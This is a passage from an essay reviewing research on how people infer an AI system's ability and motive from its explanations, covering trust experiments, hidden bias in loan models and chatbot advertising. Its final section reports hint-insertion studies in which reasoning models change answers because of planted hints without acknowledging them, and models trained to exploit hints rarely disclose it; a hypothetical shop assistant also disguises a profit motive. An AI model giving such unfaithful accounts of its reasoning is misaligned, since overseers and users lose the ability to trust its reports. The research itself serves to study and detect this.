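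The results support part of the paper's warning. One-sided explanations and traces made people more favourable to the model overall. People who saw them accepted 66.0% and 64.5% of its answers respectively, compared with 57.3% for people who saw the answers alone, although only half of the answers were right. People who read two-sided explanations were no more favourable than those who saw the answers alone, also accepting 57.3%, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

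These differences are uncertain, however. In each condition, 25 people judged eight answers each, giving about 200 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two conditions is about 5 points. Traces and two-sided explanations each raised accuracy by 6.6 points over the answer alone, which could easily be chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is better supported, because it is a little over twice its standard error.

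### Which explanation is better depends on the stakes

Traces led people to accept more right answers, and two-sided explanations led them to reject more wrong ones. The two tied on accuracy because rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one counted equally toward payment. They would no longer tie if one mistake were worse than the other, and the comparison also depends on how often the model is right.

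Suppose that accepting a right answer saves 10 hours and accepting a wrong one loses 20, as in the laptop example, and that rejecting an answer saves and loses no time. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the average time saved or lost per answer, in hours, would be as follows.

| Answers that are right | Accept every answer | Judge from the answer alone | Read the trace | Read a two-sided explanation |
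|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5.0 | −2.4 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| 90% | +7.0 | +4.4 | +5.7 | +5.2 |

If only half of the answers are right, two-sided explanations do the least harm, but the reader would do better to reject every answer. If 90% are right, she would do better to accept them all without reading anything, because her own judgement would make her reject too many good ones. At these stakes, reading the trace beats both accepting every answer and rejecting every answer when between about 59% and 79% of answers are right. Judging from the answer alone beats both only when between about 64% and 70% are right.

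Real readers would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be right 90% of the time, so the figures would change. But the calculation shows that an explanation can improve a reader's judgement and still leave her worse off than if she had relied on the model's good track record. Ferrario and Loi's case for relying on tests is strongest for models with such a record.

### How an explanation feels to its reader

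Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. If anything, the traces should have rated higher, because the model wrote them while working towards its answer, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanations later to defend answers it had not produced.

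Participants relied heavily on whether a trace felt helpful when deciding whether to accept an answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. An unhelpful trace was therefore fairly useful evidence against an answer, but a helpful one was weak evidence for it. Palod and colleagues suggest that step-by-step text reminds readers of a human expert at work, which leads them to infer that the answer must be right. This resembles the explainability heuristic, except that readers respond to the style of the explanation and not just to its presence.

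Researchers could use the experiment to tell whether people's trust in single answers was warranted, but not whether explanations help people judge a model as a whole, because everyone judged the same model, with half of its answers wrong. Palod and colleagues also kept participants from looking anything up because they wanted them to depend on the explanation, whereas many real users can at least open a source.

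### Checking an explanation against the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents the verdict depended on, which they could open on the same screen. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

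One group saw explanations of the verdict. Another saw explanations of why the model was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. A third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy invested in building it. The model called this false, and its explanation cited a passage in one document stating that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. Participants could open the document and find the passage.

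| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Participants in all three groups were about 37 to 39 percentage points more likely to use the model's verdict when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and no detectable effect on trust. But participants who had an explanation opened fewer documents and reached decisions of similar quality, which is a modest benefit if the explanation is sound.

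In their comments, several participants said they treated a verdict that contradicted the documents as a sign that the model was untrustworthy. Some looked for bad arguments, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." These participants used the explanations as evidence of the model's ability. But people who had only the documents separated right verdicts from wrong ones just as well, so it isn't clear that the explanations gave participants any information that the documents did not.

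The design could detect unwarranted trust because half of the verdicts were wrong. Since every group had the documents, it could not measure how much they helped. Physics exam problems are harder to judge than claims about windmills, so the gap of 37 points can't be compared directly with the gap of about 21 points that traces produced in the exam experiment.

People may have used the evidence because it was easy to access. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues report that in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the sources were links to other websites, participants clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Sources still reduced reliance on wrong answers in that experiment. Warren and colleagues suspect that people responded more to the websites' good reputation than to what the pages said.

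Even when people could read the documents themselves, they sometimes relied on superficial cues. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess which were reliable, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. Participants also used the model's verdict more often when it was highly certain (62.6% of the time) than when it was not (46.5%), although the researchers had designed the experiment so that certain verdicts were no more likely to be right than uncertain ones. The scout robot's confidence had been a useful warning because it fell when its sensors disagreed, but participants in the fact-checking experiment had no way to know that the percentage on their screen was less informative.

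### Feeling that one understands

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied people's sense of understanding directly. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain an AI system's predictions, such as a photograph of a circuit board coloured to show where the system had detected a possible defect. Participants rated each chart twice, once on its own and once with a description written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with statements that they understood how the system works and that they trusted its prediction.

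The descriptions raised the average rating of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and the average rating of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in understanding. People whose rating of understanding rose by one point tended to raise their rating of trust by 0.682 points. Understanding rose by 0.351 points on average, so it accounts for 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.24 points of the 0.255-point rise in trust, which leaves almost nothing for other factors to explain.

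This fits the idea that explanations produce trust by making people feel that they understand, but it doesn't prove it. As Truss and colleagues acknowledge, they measured the feeling of understanding without changing it separately. Someone who liked the descriptions might have given higher ratings for both understanding and trust. The descriptions also did more than explain the chart. The one for the circuit board included a result from an earlier study, in which such images had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Learning that might make a reader trust the system more, even if she still couldn't read the picture.

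The design cannot distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust, because the researchers did not vary whether the predictions were correct or test whether participants understood the charts. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included the description, and even that difference could be chance. Either the description made the charts quicker to read, or many people skimmed it.

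Trust could also have risen for every chart because people treated any clear description as a point in the system's favour. Researchers could check this by applying Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust and comparing systems that use sensible features with systems that use irrelevant ones. The tests of comprehension and error detection that Truss and colleagues recommend for high-stakes uses would also help.

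### When the inference succeeds

People can infer ability from an explanation when a wrong answer leaves a visible flaw in the explanation and the reader is able to notice it. The chance that she catches a wrong answer in this way is the product of two probabilities:

P(catches it) = P(flaw shows) × P(notices it, if it shows)

Suppose that 30 of an assistant's 100 laptop recommendations are unsuitable. A flaw is visible in 80% of the explanations for these, and an informed buyer notices 75% of the visible flaws. She therefore rejects 60% of the unsuitable laptops, or 18 of the 30. If she also wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 suitable ones, she accepts 63 suitable laptops and 12 unsuitable ones, so 84% of those she accepts are suitable. For a buyer who notices only 25% of the visible flaws, the figure is 72%, barely above the 70% she would get by accepting every recommendation. The informed buyer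 does no better, at 71%, if the explanations are so polished that a flaw is visible in only 20% of those for unsuitable laptops.

How well people can check a model's answer depends partly on what they already know. Before each exam problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. People who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, and no explanation improved their accuracy. Among people who thought they might solve the problem, two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 47% to 64%. Among people who could not solve it, reasoning traces helped most, raising accuracy from 47% to 59%. The groups were small, but explanations seem to help most when readers can follow an argument they could not have produced themselves.

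Whether people can check an explanation also depends on the knowledge and evidence they have. Participants in the fact-checking experiment needed no special knowledge to see that a document did not support the model's verdict. Warren and colleagues warn that this may not hold for longer or more complex documents, or for explanations that pick out a few convenient passages.

Whether an explanation reveals a flaw depends on how it was produced. The scout robot reported observations from the same sensors that misled it, so its report showed signs of a broken camera. The one-sided explanations of exam answers came from a model whose task was to argue that the answer was right. Such an argument may not reveal a mistake in the original reasoning, and this was the only kind of explanation that led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Asking for the case against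 the answer as well provides another chance to expose a flaw.

A confidence figure can help people judge when to trust a system without any supporting argument, but only if the figure is lower when the system is wrong. Even then, some errors stay hidden. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying a system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions, according to Palod and colleagues. People could not tell which answers were wrong among those with the same confidence. If an assistant is 80% confident that each of 50 laptops is suitable, and that figure is accurate, the buyer can expect about ten to be unsuitable but can't tell which.

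As AI systems improve, it may become harder to judge their abilities from their explanations. Better systems make fewer mistakes, and the obvious ones are likely to disappear first because developers can see them too. A user might read hundreds of sound explanations and correctly conclude that the system is very able, but she would then have little practice at noticing the occasional wrong one.

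## What people conclude about motive from explanations

The student may never learn from the results that an assistant serves the shop's interests, so its explanation may be the best evidence of its motive that she gets before she pays.

### Which explanations change which belief

In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat measured consumers' initial beliefs about a shopping agent, when they had little or no track record to go by. "How" explanations strengthened consumers' belief in the agent's competence and benevolence, "why" explanations strengthened belief in its benevolence, and "trade-off" explanations strengthened belief in its integrity. Wang's thesis reports the same pattern.

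Suppose the assistant tells the student that it removed every laptop above $1,000 and sorted the rest by weight and battery life. A knowledgeable friend might have done the same, which suggests competence. Each step is also based on something she asked for, which suggests benevolence.

An explanation of why an AI assistant is asking a question matters because the same question can serve different aims. A shopping assistant may ask about a customer's budget to find something she can afford, or to learn how much she is willing to pay. If it explains that it will exclude anything over her budget, she has some reason to think it is asking for her sake. She learns little about its ability, since almost any assistant can filter by price.

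A trade-off explanation includes the drawback along with the advantage, for example that a laptop 300 grams lighter would cost $120 more. A salesman who wanted to sell the more expensive laptop might have mentioned only the weight. But the comparison doesn't necessarily show concern for a particular customer, because an honest assistant would give it to every customer. That may be why trade-off explanations affected belief in the assistant's integrity but not in its benevolence.

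People do not seem to conclude that an agent is on their side just because they think it gives good advice. In a 2016 experiment, Wang and Benbasat found that how good an agent's advice seemed, how much effort it seemed to require and how far it seemed to restrict the user's way of choosing affected only belief in its competence. Perceived transparency affected belief in its competence, benevolence and integrity. Users seem to have also wanted some idea of how the agent worked.

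But transparency in that study was the user's impression, which a shop could create without revealing its ranking rule. The 2007 experiment likewise tested how different explanations change beliefs about an agent, and a stronger belief in the agent's benevolence is not evidence that it is benevolent. To apply Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, researchers would also have to give some people an agent that serves the shop.

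### An agent that claims to be honest or fair

A system can also state its principles. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) tested three such statements on 160 people who estimated the calories in photographs of food. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose one of four calorie counts. They saw the AI agent's choice and its explanation, and ticked a box if they thought the agent could estimate better than they could. They then submitted either their own answer or the agent's. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and the top scorers could win a voucher. The agent was right in 11 of the 15 rounds.

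Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- The baseline explanation gave the source of the data, the estimated calories and the answer.
- The honesty explanation began by stating that honesty is important, then admitted what the agent was unsure about and explained what its confidence figure meant.
- The transparency explanation began with the importance of transparency and described how the agent had reached its answer, with pictures of similar dishes.
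- The fairness explanation began with the importance of being fair and unbiased, then described possible bias in the data. For an Indian curry, it stated that only Western people had labelled the ingredients and that none of them was a chef.

Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to know how often trust was appropriate, and they defined this formally. T is the person's trust in the agent for the task, and B is her belief about her own trustworthiness at it. TW stands for actual trustworthiness, which here means how close an answer came to the correct one. Trust is appropriate in either of these cases:

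T > B, and TW(agent) ≥ TW(human), and she selects the agent

T < B, and TW(human) ≥ TW(agent), and she selects herself

Suppose the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, and 97 is correct. A participant picks 66, which is 31 off, and the agent picks 143, which is 46 off. Her trust is appropriate if she thinks she is the better judge and submits her own answer. If she thinks the agent is better and submits its answer, she over-trusts it. If the agent were better and she relied on herself, she would under-trust it. Mehrotra and colleagues call it inconsistency when people choose against their own stated belief, which may turn out well or badly.

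| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Fairness explanations raised the odds of appropriate trust by about 80% compared with the baseline, and the other two kinds made no significant difference. The improvement was mostly in consistency. People who read about possible bias made choices that agreed more often with what they said they believed, but the choices were only slightly better, if at all. The share of rounds in which people submitted an answer at least as good as the alternative (the sum of the first two rows) was 74.5% with baseline explanations and 77.0% with fairness explanations,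 a difference small enough to be chance.

People also seem to have been more willing to follow the agent when it admitted possible bias. Mehrotra and colleagues think that fairness explanations had this effect by increasing trust. One participant reasoned that if the assistant called its data biased, this was probably true, and that the assistant was "more trustworthy than my common sense". The participant took the admission as a sign of good character. But the admission also contained information about the agent's ability. Someone who learns that no Indian cook labelled the curry has a reason to doubt the agent's answer about curry, whatever they think of its principles.

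Honesty explanations reduced the effect of the agent's mistakes on trust. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and could adjust a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100. Other things being equal, the meter was about 8 points higher with honesty explanations than with baseline ones when the agent had just been wrong, but only about 3 points higher when it had just been right. One participant who saw honesty explanations wrote that the agent mostly talked about being honest and added, "I think it is, so I trust it."

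All four groups received the same answers from the same software, and Mehrotra and colleagues wrote the explanations, so the claim to be honest was no evidence that one group's agent was more honest than another's. The claim still made participants feel more trust, but it didn't make their trust appropriate more often. The researchers didn't ask participants how honest or fair they thought the agent was, and they scored its trustworthiness by accuracy alone. Their results show that talk of integrity can change trust and choices, but not whether people can tell an agent with integrity from one without it.

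### Bias that a true explanation leaves hidden

Fairness is a better test of that because researchers can build an unfair system and see who notices. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) did this with loan applications. They took real loan records from a lending website and added invented genders so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to favour men.

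In one version of the experiment, the model used each applicant's gender, a protected feature, which lenders may not legally consider. In the other, it used the applicant's university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university served as a proxy, or stand-in, for gender, and the model could disadvantage women without receiving their gender.

The 350 participants saw the model's predictions while judging whether applicants would repay on time. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Goyal and colleagues drew the charts from the model's actual weights, so the explanations were faithful in both versions. After ten applicants, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. They also gave reasons for any disagreement with its predictions.

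The researchers then disclosed the bias, telling everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men and that lenders should keep this figure above 80%. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges women were more likely to have attended. Everyone then judged ten more applicants and answered the same questions.

The table shows how explanations and disclosures changed the answers. "Parity" is participants' approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

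| What changed | Fairness rating | Named unfairness as a reason to disagree | Women approved | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender version: explanation added | −0.89 | +33 points | −13 points | −0.13 |
| University version: explanation added | +0.11 (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| University version, with explanation: bias disclosed | −0.43 | +3 points (n.s.) | +7 points | +0.10 |
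| University version, with explanation: bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.66 | +22 points | +10 points | +0.16 |

People recognised the system as unfair when the chart showed gender counting against a woman, but not when it showed Bryn Mawr, a women's college, counting against her. A true explanation can therefore fail to reveal a motive when the reader lacks a fact that connects the stated reason with the real effect. For example, the assistant might truthfully tell the student that it ranks laptops by how soon they can arrive. She might think this considerate unless she knew that the shop keeps only its most profitable models in the nearby warehouse.

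In the university version, explanations even raised participants' ratings of the system's predictability by 0.69 points, although its predictions were as biased as before. People who have seen a system's reasons may feel that they know it better without having learned whom those reasons favour.

The decisions are more worrying than the ratings, because explanations led participants to approve fewer women in both versions, including the one in which they had noticed the bias. Their comments suggest how this happened. People who mentioned a university relied on their own opinion of it when they saw no explanations, but some who saw explanations adopted the model's assessment and wrote, for example, that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. They took a sign of bias as information about the applicant. Even after the disclosure, one participant accepted that the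 system treated women worse but still trusted its ability, writing, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

There was some basis for this, because the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data. Participants who followed the model more closely were slightly more accurate but less fair. Judging decisions by accuracy alone would have favoured the unfair ones, so a good track record can't show whether a system keeps to principles its users accept.

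Disclosure helped people see the indirect bias and also lowered their trust. Goyal and colleagues found that, among people who had explanations, revealing both the bias and its link to the colleges lowered confidence in the system by 0.33 points and the feeling of safety in relying on it by 0.25 points, and raised wariness by 0.29 points. These changes were in the right direction, since the system had failed a common legal test of fairness.

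But disclosure mainly undid the harm explanations had done. People who had both an explanation and a disclosure treated women about as fairly as people who had neither, with differences in parity of no more than 0.03. Some of the improvement may also have come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, since being told that a model approves too few women is a strong hint to approve more. Participants in every condition were still fairer than the model alone.

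In the university version, where the bias was hardest to see, people who had said beforehand that they tended to trust AI rated the biased system as fairer. In the gender version, this attitude had no significant effect on fairness ratings. The explanation there was clear enough that trusting and distrustful people reached similar conclusions.

### Reading an explanation with the seller in mind

Buyers seldom see how a site ranks its products, but they often know who profits from a sale. Friestad and Wright argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) that people learn over their lives what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge whenever they suspect that someone is trying to influence them. Once a person recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a buyer may treat "Only three left in stock" as helpful information at first, but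 see it as a sales tactic after finding it on every page of the site.

The same explanation can therefore affect two people differently. Suppose one student doesn't know that the assistant earns the shop a commission on some laptops. She puts the probability that it serves her at 0.8, and she thinks any assistant would praise the laptop it recommends, so its praise leaves her at 0.8. Another student knows about the commission and starts at 0.5. She thinks an assistant that serves the buyer gives unreserved praise 60% of the time and one that serves the shop gives it 90% of the time. After reading such praise, she puts the probability at

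0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

Knowing about the commission can also increase trust in the assistant. Suppose assistants that serve the buyer recommend a no-commission laptop 50% of the time, and assistants that serve the shop do so 10% of the time. If the assistant recommends one, the second student's probability that it serves the buyer rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The first student can't draw this conclusion because she doesn't know that the recommendation cost the shop anything.

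Persuasion knowledge protects people only if they realise that someone is trying to sell them something. Chatbots make that harder, because an advertisement can look like ordinary advice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled advertisements or with unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more favourably. Once they learned of the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the answers less.

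The favourable ratings were poor evidence of the chatbot's motive, because people gave them without knowing that someone stood to gain from the answer. Disclosure gave them a reason to read the same text differently. Companies therefore have an incentive to hide advertisements, since labelling them reduces trust immediately, while hiding them reduces trust only if users find out. If the label lowers users' trust more than the honesty of labelling raises it, they may end up trusting the less honest company more.

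Suspicion can also go too far. A sponsored laptop may still be the best one for the student, and if she rejects every recommendation that a shop profits from, she will reject many good ones.

### Whether a failure looks like a mistake or a choice

People also question an assistant's motive after something has gone wrong. Suppose the student's new laptop runs for 5 hours on a charge instead of 14. The assistant might explain that its product data contained the wrong figure, which attributes the fault to its ability, or that it had given priority to laptops the shop needed to clear, which attributes the fault to its motive.

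Research on how people judge one another suggests that the second explanation should do more lasting damage. Reeder and Brewer (1979) proposed that people weigh evidence about ability and morality differently. A success is more informative about skill than a failure, because a skilled person sometimes performs badly but an unskilled person can't perform brilliantly. When people judge morality, one dishonest act is more informative than many honest ones, since dishonest people tell the truth much of the time and honest people seldom cheat.

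Suppose the student starts out 60% sure that the assistant is able and 60% sure that it is honest. Able assistants recommend an unsuitable laptop 10% of the time, and poor ones 30% of the time. Honest assistants mislead a buyer by oversight 1% of the time, and dishonest ones mislead a buyer 10% of the time. If we treat each recommendation and each statement as independent evidence, her beliefs change as follows.

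| | At the start | After one failure | After ten good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is able | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Probability that it is honest | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

After ten good recommendations, the user has more confidence in the assistant's ability than she had before she lost it. But ten honest statements restore little of her belief in its honesty, because a dishonest assistant would probably have made most of them too.

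The asymmetry affects what a person should say after a failure. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim and colleagues had participants judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of filing the wrong return on purpose. An apology admits guilt, and people forgive ignorance more easily than dishonesty.

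Experiments with robots have not reproduced this pattern reliably. Sebo and colleagues (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the violation as a matter of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied responsibility. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented it as a matter of integrity and denied responsibility, the pairing one might have expected to work best. This may be because the players had seen the robot break its promise and so could not believe the denial, while Kim's participants had only an accusation to go on.

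Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises after a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023). None fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity, and denials worked worst. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues report in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025) that earlier studies disagree about whether apologies or denials work better after violations of integrity.

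Their own experiment isolates the effect of the explanation better, because the failure stayed the same and only the explanation for it changed. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, carried out two missions in a simulated war zone, where they had to follow a partner that could detect explosives. Half had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. On each mission, after one successful warning, an explosive went off harmlessly a few metres ahead of the participant.

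The partner then explained its advice. On one mission, it admitted that its advice had been wrong and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had put the participant in danger. Participants rated its ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it and after the explanation.

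| Average rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the explosion and before the explanation, participants rated the partner about equally on both missions. They mostly blamed its ability, and their ratings of its ability fell about twice as much as their ratings of its benevolence or integrity. When the partner then blamed its sensor, benevolence ratings returned to where they had started. When it instead described a choice it had made, they fell further and ended 1.1 points lower than in the sensor case. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice.

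Kox and colleagues expected that admitting to weak sensors would do little to raise belief in the partner's ability, but that belief rose by 0.6 points. They suggest that the admission worked as an apology or showed that the partner understood what had happened. Participants may also have blamed the sensor rather than the partner. One wrote that the human soldier had trusted his device, and some made the same distinction for the robot, although its sensors were part of it.

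The ratings may have recovered partly because people simply got over their fright. Every participant received an explanation, so we can't tell how far the ratings would have recovered without one. Belief in ability rose by similar amounts after both explanations, which is consistent with this. But it can't account for perceived benevolence, which rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

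The two explanations gave different causes for the failure, but only the partner that blamed its sensor also admitted that it had failed to advise the participant correctly. A partner that explained its choice and then admitted that the choice was wrong might have lost less goodwill. The experiment therefore shows that how a partner explains a failure can change beliefs about its motive, but it does not show how much of the change came from learning that the partner had chosen the risk.

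Kox and colleagues had also expected people to judge the human and the robot differently. They cite earlier work by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by results. In one study, for instance, people blamed humans for diverting a runaway trolley to kill fewer people but blamed robots for not diverting it. In Kox's simulated war zone, participants judged both partners by their apparent intentions, and the researchers found no difference between the two. With only 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also figures on a screen whom participants could hear but not answer, which may have made them seem more alike than a soldier and a robot would in the field.

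Participants may have been reasonable to see their partner as less benevolent after the choice. They had learned that it would put speed before their safety, and someone who cares more about safety should depend on such a partner less. Yet the partner took the risk for the mission, not for a selfish aim. People can therefore see a system as less benevolent because it balances their interests against a shared goal, even if they would accept that goal themselves.

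But the explanation helps people calibrate their trust only if it is true, and these participants could not check it. The explosion looked the same whether the partner had missed the device or accepted the risk. The student's battery would also look the same under either explanation, so a shop that had told its assistant to clear old stock could keep more of her goodwill by blaming the product data.

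## Whether a language model's account of itself is true

The student can reason correctly from an explanation and still be wrong about the assistant if the explanation doesn't report what produced the recommendation. Suppose the assistant says it chose a laptop for its weight and battery life. She confirms both figures on the manufacturer's page, concludes that the assistant picks light machines for people who travel, and recommends the assistant to her brother, who takes the same train. If the assistant actually picked the laptop with the highest profit margin, it may recommend a heavy one to her brother next month.

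Such an explanation is plausible, meaning it convinces its reader, but not faithful. Checking the facts in an explanation doesn't test its faithfulness. The laptop was light, and that was a plausible reason for choosing it, but it wasn't the assistant's reason. People in the fact-checking experiment could see whether a document supported the model's verdict, but not whether the model had used that document to reach it.

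### Inserting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they set up cases in which they already know one of the reasons. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the features in their step-by-step explanations.

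Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a later form of the test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and its reasoning trace.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random and ask the question again with a hint that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.
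4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose traces acknowledge it. If a hint changes 30 answers and 12 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40%. In the other 18 cases, the model might have switched from B to C after reading the professor's opinion, then defended C with a chemical argument without mentioning the opinion.

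The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic that used six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take a long trace as a sign of candour. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

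### Why the rates vary so much

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. A written hint changed the answer in about a third of the runs, or 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, acknowledged the hint 56.3% and 81.0% of the time.

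DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies applied different standards for what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's own data show that the standard matters a great deal. In one method, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged only the traces that contained none.

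| Hint | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

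The professor hint has the second-lowest faithfulness rate by one method and the highest by the other. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will work the problem out itself, and then answer C. The word search counts that trace as faithful, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. Both are defensible readings of "acknowledge", so a single faithfulness rate means little unless readers know which standard produced it.

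The lowest rate, 35.5% for the earlier-conversation hint, may also be too low. Models sometimes change an answer when a prompt changes in any way, and some of these changes will match the hint by chance. In a sixth condition, Young gave no written hint and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers changed to it. If as many answers changed by chance with the earlier-conversation hint, and none of those traces acknowledged the hint, the rate among answers the hint did change was about 50%.

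Models may leave out these influences without trying to hide them. If they were hiding embarrassing influences, they should mention a stolen answer least often, but Sonnet judged that they acknowledged that hint most often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models comment on a strange or harmful hint but work a helpful one into their argument without mentioning it. If so, a shop's assistant would often not tell the laptop buyer what influenced it, because those influences are more likely to be ordinary than strange.

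What she sees also depends on whether the shop displays the trace or the final answer. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a keyword search can't distinguish suppression from brevity. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

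The hint test also checks for only one influence, which the researchers chose, so a trace that acknowledges the professor may still be wrong about everything else. Other researchers therefore alter the trace itself. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut traces short or inserted mistakes to see whether the model's answer changed. If it doesn't change, the answer probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. They found that the effect varied considerably from task to task.

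### Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

A test that relies on fooling a model stops working once the model is hard to fool. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. This test doesn't require the model to make a mistake. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age.

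Their method uses a second language model as the observer. It sees the first model's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

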